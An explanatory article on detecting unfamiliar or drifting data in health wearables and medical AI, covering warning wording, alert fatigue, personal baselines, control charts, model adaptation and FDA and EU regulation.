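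The clinicians had ticked a box to confirm that a deferral was not an opinion about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have read it as "no", or that the displayed predictions drew attention away from the missing one. The share of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

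The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may have affected the comparison. Jabbour and colleagues also chose which predictions to withhold by looking up the true diagnoses, which no real detector can do. A product with a single output might not have the same problem, because there would be no other predictions to distract clinicians. Still, a team that refers flagged readings to clinicians should measure the clinicians' error rate with the referral message on screen, and use that rate when deciding whether to withhold predictions.

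### Wearable users acting on their own data

Patients who record their own ECGs have to interpret a failed reading without a clinician present. Karregat, Vooijs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Dutch patients with palpitations who had worn an ECG watch and a conventional chest monitor for a week (*Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*). Some felt insecure when they got unreadable results. One man said failed recordings made him less certain that the watch was measuring correctly, so a warning about one recording can reduce trust in the rest. Some patients liked that the watch, unlike the chest monitor, confirmed when a recording had succeeded.

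Two patients got a result suggesting a possible heart rhythm disorder. One contacted an out-of-hours doctor. The other felt anxious but followed the researchers' advice to seek help only if symptoms required it. The app's message for possible atrial fibrillation told users to contact a health professional, so patients had conflicting instructions.

The watch's label also affects which recordings a doctor sees. In the trial by Ahluwalia and colleagues, patients recorded a median of 170 ECGs over a year and sent in a median of 1.9% of them, favouring those not labelled normal. A recording wrongly labelled normal may therefore never reach a doctor who could correct the label.

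For *Wearing Trust* (2026), Meng, Liu and colleagues interviewed 31 people in China aged 61 to 76 about how they judged their health wearables. Many relied on price, brand and how busy the display looked. One participant distrusted a device that showed only a heart-rate number because it felt "empty", and preferred one with graphs, despite being unable to explain them. Another took constant updates as proof that the device was always monitoring. Users could therefore think a watch that withholds doubtful readings is worse than one that displays a number even when the signal is poor.

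After longer use, participants compared readings with how they felt. One believed a poor sleep score only when tired. This is a reasonable check for sleep, but it fails for conditions that people can't feel, including many episodes of atrial fibrillation. Meng and colleagues recommend showing sensor contact, wearing time and low-confidence notices next to the reading, where people decide whether to believe it. They based these recommendations on the interviews and haven't tested them.

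### Choosing a number, a label or no result

None of these studies compared showing a number, showing a label and withholding the result for the same unfamiliar input, so the evidence for choosing between them is indirect. Park and colleagues' results show that a number can change people's trust, but Cao and colleagues found that its format matters. They tested four conditions: no figure, the model's raw confidence, a calibrated percentage (adjusted to match how often the model is right) and a calibrated frequency. Participants were more likely to adopt the AI's answer at higher model confidence only when they saw the frequency. No format significantly reduced how often they switched to a wrong answer.

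In the frequency message, participants read that the AI would predict 72 of 100 samples like this one to be benign, and that 51 of those 72 would really be benign. The 72 is odd, since a model should give nearly the same answer to nearly identical samples. A simpler version would be "when the app gave results like this, 72 in 100 were right". But a developer can write that only after testing the model on similar inputs. For an unfamiliar input there may be no such test, and an invented percentage would be worse than none.

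A short label suits most consumer products. It can say that the input is unlike the data used to develop the app and that the result may be wrong. The doctors who saw Radensky and colleagues' mock-ups mostly found short alerts enough, so extra detail can go behind a link.

### Naming the cause

A "sensor loose" warning is more useful than an "unfamiliar data" warning because it gives the user something to fix. In an example from Wang and colleagues, more than half of the uncertainty in a lung-cancer prediction came from an entry that recorded only whether the patient smoked. An oncologist responded that doctors needed to know how much the patient smoked, so the explanation had identified a useful question.

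The watch needs a separate check, such as a measurement of skin contact, before it reports a loose sensor, and the developer needs to know how often that check is right. Suppose 70 of 100 flagged recordings come from loose straps and 30 from a heart rhythm missing from the training data. If the watch reported a loose strap every time, it would be wrong in 30 cases and would prompt the wearer to adjust a watch that already fits.

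A warning that names a true cause can also lead users to overlook a more important one. Atrial fibrillation appeared in 57% of the recordings that Ahluwalia's patients sent in with the label "high heart rate", a label that a user who had just climbed the stairs might easily dismiss.

A label can also reflect the limits of the product more than the patient's condition. Iqhrammullah and colleagues found that watch algorithms returned an inconclusive result for about 15% of ECGs. The Apple Watch can't classify a rhythm above 150 beats a minute, and the limit is 120 for Samsung's watch and 100 for Withings'. At 110 beats a minute, the same person could get a result from the Apple and Samsung watches but not from the Withings. The watch could make the reason clear by displaying "Your heart rate is too high for this watch to analyse" instead of "inconclusive".

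### Wording that doesn't sound like a diagnosis

"Abnormal", "irregular" and "anomaly" are ordinary terms for unfamiliar data, but on a heart monitor they sound like signs of disease. "Unusual" can suggest that the AI has made a discovery. One physician in Radensky and colleagues' interviews thought an alert about an area outside the lungs implied that the case was exceptional and the AI's conclusion brilliant, when the alert was meant as a reason for doubt.

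| Situation | Wording to avoid | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Poor skin contact, confirmed by a separate check | "Abnormal signal" | "The watch isn't touching your skin properly. Tighten the strap and record again." |
| A flag with no known cause | "Irregular heart data detected" | "The app can't analyse this recording. Your heart rhythm may or may not be normal." |
| Heart rate outside the supported range | "Inconclusive" | "Your heart rate is too high for this app to analyse. It has not ruled out atrial fibrillation." |
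| A result shown despite a flag | "Confidence: 45%" | "This photo is unlike those used to develop the app. The result may be wrong." |

A heart monitor's message should also tell users with symptoms such as chest pain to seek help straight away. These wordings are suggestions, and a team should test its own by asking users what they think the message means and what they would do next. If several users think the second message means "my heart is fine", it needs rewriting.

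### Alert fatigue

People who get many alerts may stop responding to them. The best evidence from people acting on their own data comes from diabetes, where glucose sensors and insulin pumps sound alarms for high or low glucose and for device faults. *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts* (Everett, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 838 American adults with type 1 diabetes. Some used only a sensor, and others also used a pump, which in many cases adjusted the insulin automatically.

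| | Sensor only | Sensor with automatic pump |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms several times a day | 32% | 49% |
| Often or always find alarms annoying | 29% | 40% |
| Often or always ignore alarms | 20% | 36% |

The group with more alarms ignored them more often, although this doesn't prove that the number of alarms was the cause. People with an automatic pump may ignore an alarm because they expect the pump to correct the problem. Only 18% of those invited responded to the survey, and people annoyed by alarms may have been more willing to take part. Even so, 58% of all respondents said alarms were often or always effective, which suggests that many people value alarms that also irritate them.

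Alarm fatigue can lead people to ignore alarms or stop using the device. The review *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* (2025) describes a survey in which about a quarter of caregivers of children with diabetes admitted not responding to repeated alarms. In another study, half of those who had stopped using a glucose sensor gave too many alarms as a reason.

A more sensitive detector can protect fewer people if its extra false flags lead users to ignore warnings. Suppose a watch produces 100 bad readings a month. With a strict threshold, it flags 60 of them and the user heeds 90% of the warnings, so the user acts on 54. With a lower threshold, it flags 80, but the extra false flags lead the user to heed only half of the warnings, so the user acts on 40. A detector that raises a false flag every few minutes can't send a notification for each one. The app can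 put a small mark beside a doubtful reading and interrupt users only when they need to act soon. The team should also record how often users repeat a measurement after a warning, because a falling rate may be an early sign of alert fatigue.

Alarms can also make people overreact. In Everett and colleagues' survey, 32% of respondents said they often or always overcorrected low glucose after an alert, by eating or by taking too little insulin. Some low readings are false, for example when a person sleeps on the sensor and the pressure disturbs it. An OOD warning could prevent needless eating in such cases, but a mistaken warning could lead someone to ignore a dangerous low. As with other emergency alerts, the low-glucose alarm should still sound when there is an OOD warning, with a message suggesting a quick finger-prick test.

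## Tracking change in one person and across all users

An OOD score compares a single reading with the training data. After release, the phone can also compare a user's readings with that person's earlier readings, and the developer can compare this week's readings from all users with those from earlier weeks.

### What is normal for one person

A personal baseline can be as simple as an average and a standard deviation for each measurement. For a new reading *x*, the phone computes

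*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

where *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the user's own past readings. Suppose resting heart rates in the population have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and two users, Ana and Ben, record theirs every night.

| | Own average | Own standard deviation | Tonight | *z* against the population | *z* against own past |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 52 | 2 | 64 | −0.6 | +6.0 |
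| Ben | 92 | 3 | 94 | +2.4 | +0.7 |

With a limit of two standard deviations, a population check flags Ben and passes Ana, while a personal check flags Ana and passes Ben.

A population check flags Ben on most nights because of his baseline, but knowing that baseline doesn't make the model's predictions for him reliable. The training data may still include few people with a heart rate like his, and only reference measurements can show whether the model works for him. Ana's rate of 64 is a large change for her, but it is common in the training data, so an OOD detector is unlikely to flag it.

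A reading that is normal for someone can be unhealthy. In *AI on the Pulse*, Gabrielli, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) show data from a patient whose blood pressure was stable but outside the normal population range. They treat this as the patient's personal normal, which helps their system find sudden changes. But high blood pressure damages arteries even when it is stable, so a product that uses personal baselines should also keep the population limits.

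An app also has to compare readings with a baseline taken under similar conditions. Heart rate, for example, depends on what the user is doing, so the app can keep separate baselines for sleep, rest and exercise, or use only readings taken during sleep.

All of this can stay on the phone, because the comparison needs no training data and so avoids the private exchanges described earlier. The phone has to store only the number of readings, their mean and their spread for each measurement. The app should include these in an encrypted backup, or the user has to start again with every new phone.

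### The start-up period and slow change

A new baseline is unreliable because it is based on few readings. If the app knew Ana's true average and standard deviation, flagging every night more than 1.96 standard deviations from the average would flag 5% of ordinary nights. After five nights, the app has only rough estimates of both, and the same rule would flag about 15%. To keep the rate at 5%, the app would have to widen the limits to about 3.0 estimated standard deviations after five nights and 2.1 after thirty. These figures assume that the nightly readings are independent and normally distributed.

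The app needs more nights to estimate how much Ana's heart rate varies from night to night than to estimate her average. People's averages differ by about 10 beats and Ana's nights by about 2, so a single night gives a much better estimate of her average than the population figure does. For the variation, the app can start with the training group's typical night-to-night standard deviation. If that figure is 2, the limits after five nights are about 4.3 beats either side of her average, compared with about 6 if the app uses the standard deviation estimated from her own nights. The group figure is a poor fit for people whose heart rate naturally varies a lot, so the app should switch to the personal figure as readings accumulate.

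The start-up period should be long enough to include ordinary variation, such as weekends and, for many women, a full menstrual cycle. If the user has a fever in the first week, the app will treat the fever as normal. Until the baseline is ready, the app should display a message that it is still learning and use population limits.

After start-up, many baselines keep updating so that they can follow the user's life. One common rule moves the average a twentieth of the way towards each new reading:

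*m*_new = *m* + 0.05 × (*x* − *m*)

This rule can miss a slow decline in health because the baseline shifts with it. If Ana's heart rate rises by 0.1 beats per minute each night for 100 nights, it goes from 52 to 62, which is five of her standard deviations. The baseline trails by only about 2 beats per minute, or one standard deviation, so the rise alone never triggers a flag.

*Agentic Anomaly Detection with ORCA-Style Dynamic Inductive Bias Adaptation* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off in choosing how much history a detector uses. Short histories catch sudden spikes but miss slow changes, and long histories dilute brief events. The paper's detector, *ORCA*, sets the length using simple statistics of the recent signal, such as its variance. On the paper's own wearable dataset, it performed about as well as the best fixed lengths, with an AUROC of 99%, so its main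 benefit is that nobody has to choose the length in advance. For nightly readings, a simpler solution is to keep a frozen copy of the start-up baseline alongside the updating one. Ana's slow rise would then show up against the frozen copy.

The app needs a separate rule for adding flagged readings to a user's baseline. If it always adds them, it will come to treat a long illness as normal, but if it never does, it will keep flagging a lasting, harmless change indefinitely. The app could hold flagged readings back for two weeks and then ask the user whether anything has changed.

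### What a departure can mean

Ana's jump from 52 to 64 might come from an infection, a new watch, a new medicine or a few weeks without exercise. Comparing the new reading with her baseline doesn't show which, but timing and other measurements provide clues. A jump on the day she paired a new watch points to the watch. An infection often also raises skin temperature and passes within days or weeks, while the effect of a new habit continues for as long as she keeps it up.

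These clues can mislead, since some people buy a new watch because they feel unwell. Wearing both watches for a week gives better evidence. If the new one reads 3 beats higher on the same nights, the app can add 3 to the old baseline instead of building a new one, and the other 9 beats of Ana's jump still need an explanation.

### Personal monitoring at home in *AI on the Pulse*

Gabrielli and colleagues tested personal baselines in the homes of six elderly patients with early-stage neurological conditions. Consumer devices recorded heart rate, breathing, blood pressure, steps and sleep every minute, while other sensors measured the air in the home and which room the patient was in. The system starts from *UniTS*, a foundation model for time series, and trains it a little further on each patient's data. It then scores new data in three steps:

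1. It takes a window of 16 readings and hides the last 8 values of the measurement it is checking.
2. The model predicts the hidden values from the first 8 and from other signals, such as physical activity. It can therefore learn that a patient's heart rate rises on the stairs.
3. The prediction error is the anomaly score. The system flags the window if the score exceeds a threshold set for that patient from the most extreme errors.

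In the first three months, the system raised 32 alerts, and a geriatrician confirmed 30 of them as real anomalies. Sensor errors caused the other two, which were among the three alerts about sleep quality. If all six patients took part throughout, the system raised about one alert per patient every 17 days, few enough for a clinician to read them all.

The figure of 30 in 32 is encouraging but weak evidence. The only assessor, a geriatrician, was already following the patients and read each alert with an explanation written by a language model, which may have made the alerts more convincing. Gabrielli and colleagues did not count missed events, because that would have required reviewing all the recordings, so the detection rate is unknown. The geriatrician rated the alerts at about 2.0 to 2.4 out of 5 for criticality, and no severe events occurred, so the study can't show whether the system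 would detect an emergency. It also doesn't report how many days of data each patient's model needed to become useful.

*UniTS* also had a higher average F1 score than 12 other methods at detecting stress from heart rate and its variability in public datasets. The F1 score combines the share of events caught with the share of alerts that are right, and *UniTS* averaged 0.82, compared with 0.67 for the next-best method. The datasets were recorded in stress and emotion experiments, so these results provide little evidence of how well it would detect illness in old age.

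The system sends its alerts to clinicians and does not keep the data on the patient's device. An on-device version would need a much smaller model, or the simple averages described above.

### Control charts for the whole product

Personal baselines can miss a fault that affects everyone slightly, such as a firmware update that adds two beats to every reading. The average over all users shows the shift much more clearly. Factories have long used control charts to find such shifts in their products, a practice called statistical process control. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied the method to OOD scores in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024).

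Their framework turns each medical image into features with a neural network and measures how similar these are to the average features of the training images. It then uses two kinds of chart. The three-sigma chart flags any value more than three standard deviations from the training mean. The cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM) adds up small deviations from day to day, so that a persistent shift builds up while random ups and downs mostly cancel. For a daily value *x*ᵢ with an expected mean of μ₀, it keeps two sums:

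*S*⁺ᵢ = max(0, *S*⁺ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − μ₀ − *k*)

*S*⁻ᵢ = min(0, *S*⁻ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − μ₀ + *k*)

The allowance *k* makes the chart ignore small deviations and is often half a standard deviation. The chart raises an alarm when *S*⁺ rises above a limit *h*, commonly four standard deviations, or when *S*⁻ falls below −*h*. (The paper prints the second condition as *S*⁻ > *h*, which can't happen because *S*⁻ is never positive.)

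Suppose a heart-monitoring app's daily average OOD score has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2, so *k* is 1 and *h* is 8. A firmware update arrives on day 3.

| Day | Average OOD score | Score − 20 − 1 | *S*⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 22 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 24 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 24 | 3 | 9: alarm |

The cumulative sum passes 8 on day 6, the fourth day of the new firmware. No single day comes near the three-sigma limit of 26, so the simpler chart would not have raised an alarm.

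With these settings and independent, normally distributed days, a CUSUM chart raises a false alarm about every 168 days on average and detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 8 days. A three-sigma chart needs about 44 days to detect the same shift. A developer who keeps 50 independent CUSUM charts for different devices and age groups would get a false alarm every three or four days on average. Raising *h* to five standard deviations increases the average time between false alarms on each chart to about 465 days, and the detection delay grows only from about 8 days to about 10.

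Zamzmi and colleagues simulated a clinic that receives 100 images a day for 60 days. In the first 30 days, up to 1% of the images were OOD. The share rose slightly in the last 30 days.

| Familiar images | OOD images | Share in month 2 | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices in the usual plane | Slices in other planes | 3–5% | First flag on day 34, most later days missed | Flag two days after the shift |
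| Adult chest X-rays | Other kinds of scan | 2–4% | Shift largely missed | Flag on day 31 |
| Adult chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | 3–5% | Not reported | Rapid flag, but also false alarms before the shift |

The children's X-rays show how a chart can detect a shift even when most individual flags are wrong. On single images, the detector caught 85.4% of the children's X-rays but also flagged 14.9% of the adults'. On a day with 4 children and 96 adults, it would flag about 3 children and 14 adults. A single flag is therefore unreliable, but a few extra unusual images every day still move the average.

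The three-sigma rule would flag only 0.3% of normally distributed scores, but it flagged 14.9% here, so these scores were far from normal. For individual inputs, a threshold taken from calibration data is safer than this rule.

A developer has to set the limits for a daily average separately from those for individual inputs, using how much the average varies between ordinary days. Zamzmi and colleagues describe using the standard deviation of individual images for both, but the standard deviation of averages of 100 independent images is only a tenth as large, so those limits would be far too wide for daily averages. They also say their thresholds adjust to incoming data, although their method fixes the limits from the training set. Fixed limits are preferable here, because a chart that keeps adjusting can adapt to slow drift and miss it, as happened with Ana's baseline.

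These results come from simulated streams of hospital images, so the delays may differ for watches. Heavy users send more windows, so the developer should average scores within each person before averaging across users. If thousands of older people get a watch for Christmas, the average OOD score may also jump in January even though nothing has broken. The developer can distinguish such a change from a fault by following a fixed group of existing users. The phones can send daily scores or flag counts with noise added, so the developer never needs the recordings.

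### When the disease changes but the inputs don't

A chart of inputs can't detect a change in how those inputs relate to the outcome. Suppose an app learned in winter that 20% of people with a certain mix of raised heart rate and poor sleep have flu. During a summer heatwave, just as many people show the same pattern, but only 2% of them have flu. The OOD scores and control charts of the inputs don't change, even though the app now overstates the risk tenfold.

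Detecting this kind of change requires knowing users' actual outcomes. The app could offer home flu tests to 50 randomly chosen users with the pattern. If the model were still accurate, about 10 would test positive, and the chance of one or no positive results would be about 1 in 5,000. Only one positive result would therefore be strong evidence that the model is out of date. Zamzmi and colleagues note that their framework can also track a model's outputs, so a developer who regularly receives test results could chart the difference between predicted and actual cases.

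Conversely, developers can't always tell from a clear shift in inputs whether accuracy will suffer, as the tests on tissue images from different sites showed. An alarm on an input chart is therefore a reason to collect labels, but it doesn't prove that the model has failed.

### Responding to confirmed drift

The chart doesn't identify the cause of a change, so the developer has to find it first. Zamzmi and colleagues point out that when children's X-rays set off an alarm, the cause might seem to be age but could equally be the site or the way it takes its images. A developer can split the scores by device, firmware, app version, region and age. If scores have changed for only one watch model, and its existing users' scores changed on the day of an update, the update is the likely cause. If each group's scores look the same as before but one group has grown, the product is reaching different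 people.

During the investigation, the developer may need to restrict use, for example by switching the prediction off only for the affected watch. Someone must already have the authority to do this. Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety organisation ECRI, urges buyers to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

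The repair depends on what went wrong. If new firmware adds two beats to every reading, subtracting two beats is better than retraining. If the model still ranks people correctly but its risks are too high or too low, recalibration may be enough. In the flu example, lowering the average risk from 20% to 2% means subtracting about 2.5 from every logit, which turns a predicted risk of 50% into one of about 7.5%. But one positive result in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 11%, so 50 tests are enough to show that the model's 20% average is too high but far too few to correct it precisely.

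The developer has to retrain the model when it no longer ranks people correctly, or when it has to learn a new device or disease. The developer then also has to refit the detector on the new training data, choose a new threshold on fresh calibration data and give the control charts a new starting mean. Without refitting, a feature-based detector would use means and distances from the old network, which don't apply to the new network's features. A separate filter would still run, but it would keep flagging the new device after the prediction model has learned to handle it.

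If the developer resets the charts before finding the cause, the fault becomes part of the new baseline. The team should also test the updated model and detector on the old devices and patient groups, because fitting a network to new data can make it perform worse on the data it was trained on earlier.

### Adapting an ECG model with few labels

Labelled data from a new setting are usually scarce, so developers often adjust part of an existing network instead of training a new one. In *ADAPTOOD*, Vavaroutas, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with a network trained on 8,528 single-lead ECG recordings to recognise atrial fibrillation. They adapted it to five other datasets, using 1,000 labelled samples for two of them and 100 for another two.

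*ADAPTOOD* first measures how far the new data lie from the original training data. It reduces the signals to one main component, computes two distances between the datasets and combines them into a severity score *D*. The score determines how many of the network's *L* layers can change:

layers = ½ × [(1 − *D*) × *L* + *L* × exp(−α*D*)]

Here α controls how quickly the number falls. The method then uses low-rank adaptation, which trains small additional matrices alongside the main weights, and tries ten combinations of training settings.

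| New data | *ADAPTOOD* accuracy | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH, healthy or not | 95.3% | 94.0% |
| PTB, healthy or not | 92.2% | 87.5% |
| MIMIC ECGs, adult or newborn | 94.2% | 88.2% |
| MIMIC optical pulse signals, adult or newborn | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| CODE, 12-lead ECGs, healthy or not | 92.2% | 89.4% |

The method had the highest accuracy on all five, by at most 6 percentage points. A few hundred labels can therefore help a lot, although accuracy alone overstates how well the model performs. On the CODE data, sensitivity was only 64.1%, so the adapted model apparently missed more than a third of the unhealthy recordings.

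It is less clear that the improvement comes from measuring severity. Vavaroutas and colleagues argue that larger shifts need more extensive retraining, but their formula retrains fewer layers as the shift grows. With 10 layers and α at 1, it unfreezes about 8 layers for a mild shift (*D* = 0.2) and about 3 for a severe one (*D* = 0.8). One of the two distances combined in *D*, the Hellinger distance, also has little effect on the score. It is at most 1 in its usual form, and the method divides it by 10 and then halves it, so it adds at most 0.05 to *D*. Some of the improvement probably comes from the search over training settings, since accuracy on the PTB data fell from 92.2% to 88.2% without it.

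Two of the tasks differ from the original one because they involve telling adults from newborns, so the experiments are closer to building new products than to repairing one that has drifted. The study reports results only on the new datasets and doesn't refit an OOD detector, so a team that copies the method would have to check performance on the original data and refit the detector.

### What regulators require

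In the United States, many wearables aren't regulated as medical devices. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on January 6, covers low-risk products intended only for general wellness. The FDA does not intend to check whether these products meet its requirements for review before sale or for reporting problems afterwards. The guidance isn't binding, and the FDA states that being covered by it doesn't show that a product is safe or effective.

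The policy can cover a watch that uses light to estimate blood pressure, oxygen or heart-rate variability, as long as the watch has no medical purpose and doesn't guide treatment. Values that look like clinical ones need validation. Devices that record and analyse ECGs are not wellness products, nor is anything intended to screen for or monitor a disease.

Wellness products can display personal baselines and trends. They can also suggest seeing a health professional when a reading is outside the range for wellness use, but they can't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or include a clinical threshold in the message. A product could probably say "Your resting heart rate has been above your usual range this week. A health professional may be able to help," but it could not say "Abnormal heart rate: possible atrial fibrillation." Wellness products also can't send ongoing alerts intended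 to manage a disease.

In July 2025, the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, over a blood-pressure feature that the agency had not cleared. According to the National Law Review's *FDA’s 2026 General Wellness Policy and What It Means for Manufacturers* (2026), the letter cited the company's daily blood-pressure estimates and its description of the insights as "medical grade". The article advises companies to repeat their review before every update, because a new feature or marketing message can change a product's legal status.

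Part of the exemption is the FDA's choice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, the law excludes software for a healthy lifestyle that has no connection with disease. The FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for wellness hardware or for software that links lifestyle to the risk of a disease, but it could start enforcing them.

Products that count as medical devices normally need the FDA's permission before sale, and some later changes to the model need a further submission. Developers can get planned changes approved in advance through an optional predetermined change control plan, which covers only the changes it describes. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends describing the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely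 effects. The 2024 version lists data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures among the methods to cover. A heart-monitor developer could use a plan to set out how it will retrain the model for each new sensor, and it would make sense to include the refitted detector and its new threshold.

The FDA is also paying ECRI to independently track how AI devices perform in American hospitals, under a contract announced on December 3 (ECRI, 2026). ECRI will analyse 12 months of data, publish the results in an online tool and test selected devices itself. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so the results won't be available soon. Because the monitoring is based in hospitals, it will reveal little about watches that people use at home.

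Hospitals often don't know how well their AI tools work. In August, ECRI (2026) published a survey of 124 people, most of them responsible for quality and safety. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35% were unsure whether they had. Nine percent reported that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

The European Union also classifies software by its intended purpose. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software for lifestyle and well-being is not a medical device. Manufacturers of medical devices must have a system for monitoring them after sale. The EU's AI Act also requires performance data to be collected and analysed throughout the life of high-risk AI systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. Like the American plan, it lets developers have future changes assessed in advance.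 The Act's original text applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028, so developers need to check which date applies to them. Neither law specifically requires an OOD detector.

Permission to sell a device is weak evidence that it helps patients. Lunde (2026) examined all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025, and looked for linked trials and publications. Only 34 had a registered prospective trial, and only 3 had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths, illness or hospital readmissions. The search could have missed studies that don't name the device, and a tool that only measures an organ on a scan may not need a trial that counts deaths. Even so, for nearly all of these devices, developers have no public evidence on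 patient outcomes that they could use to judge whether data drift, or a detector that responds to it, affects patients' health.
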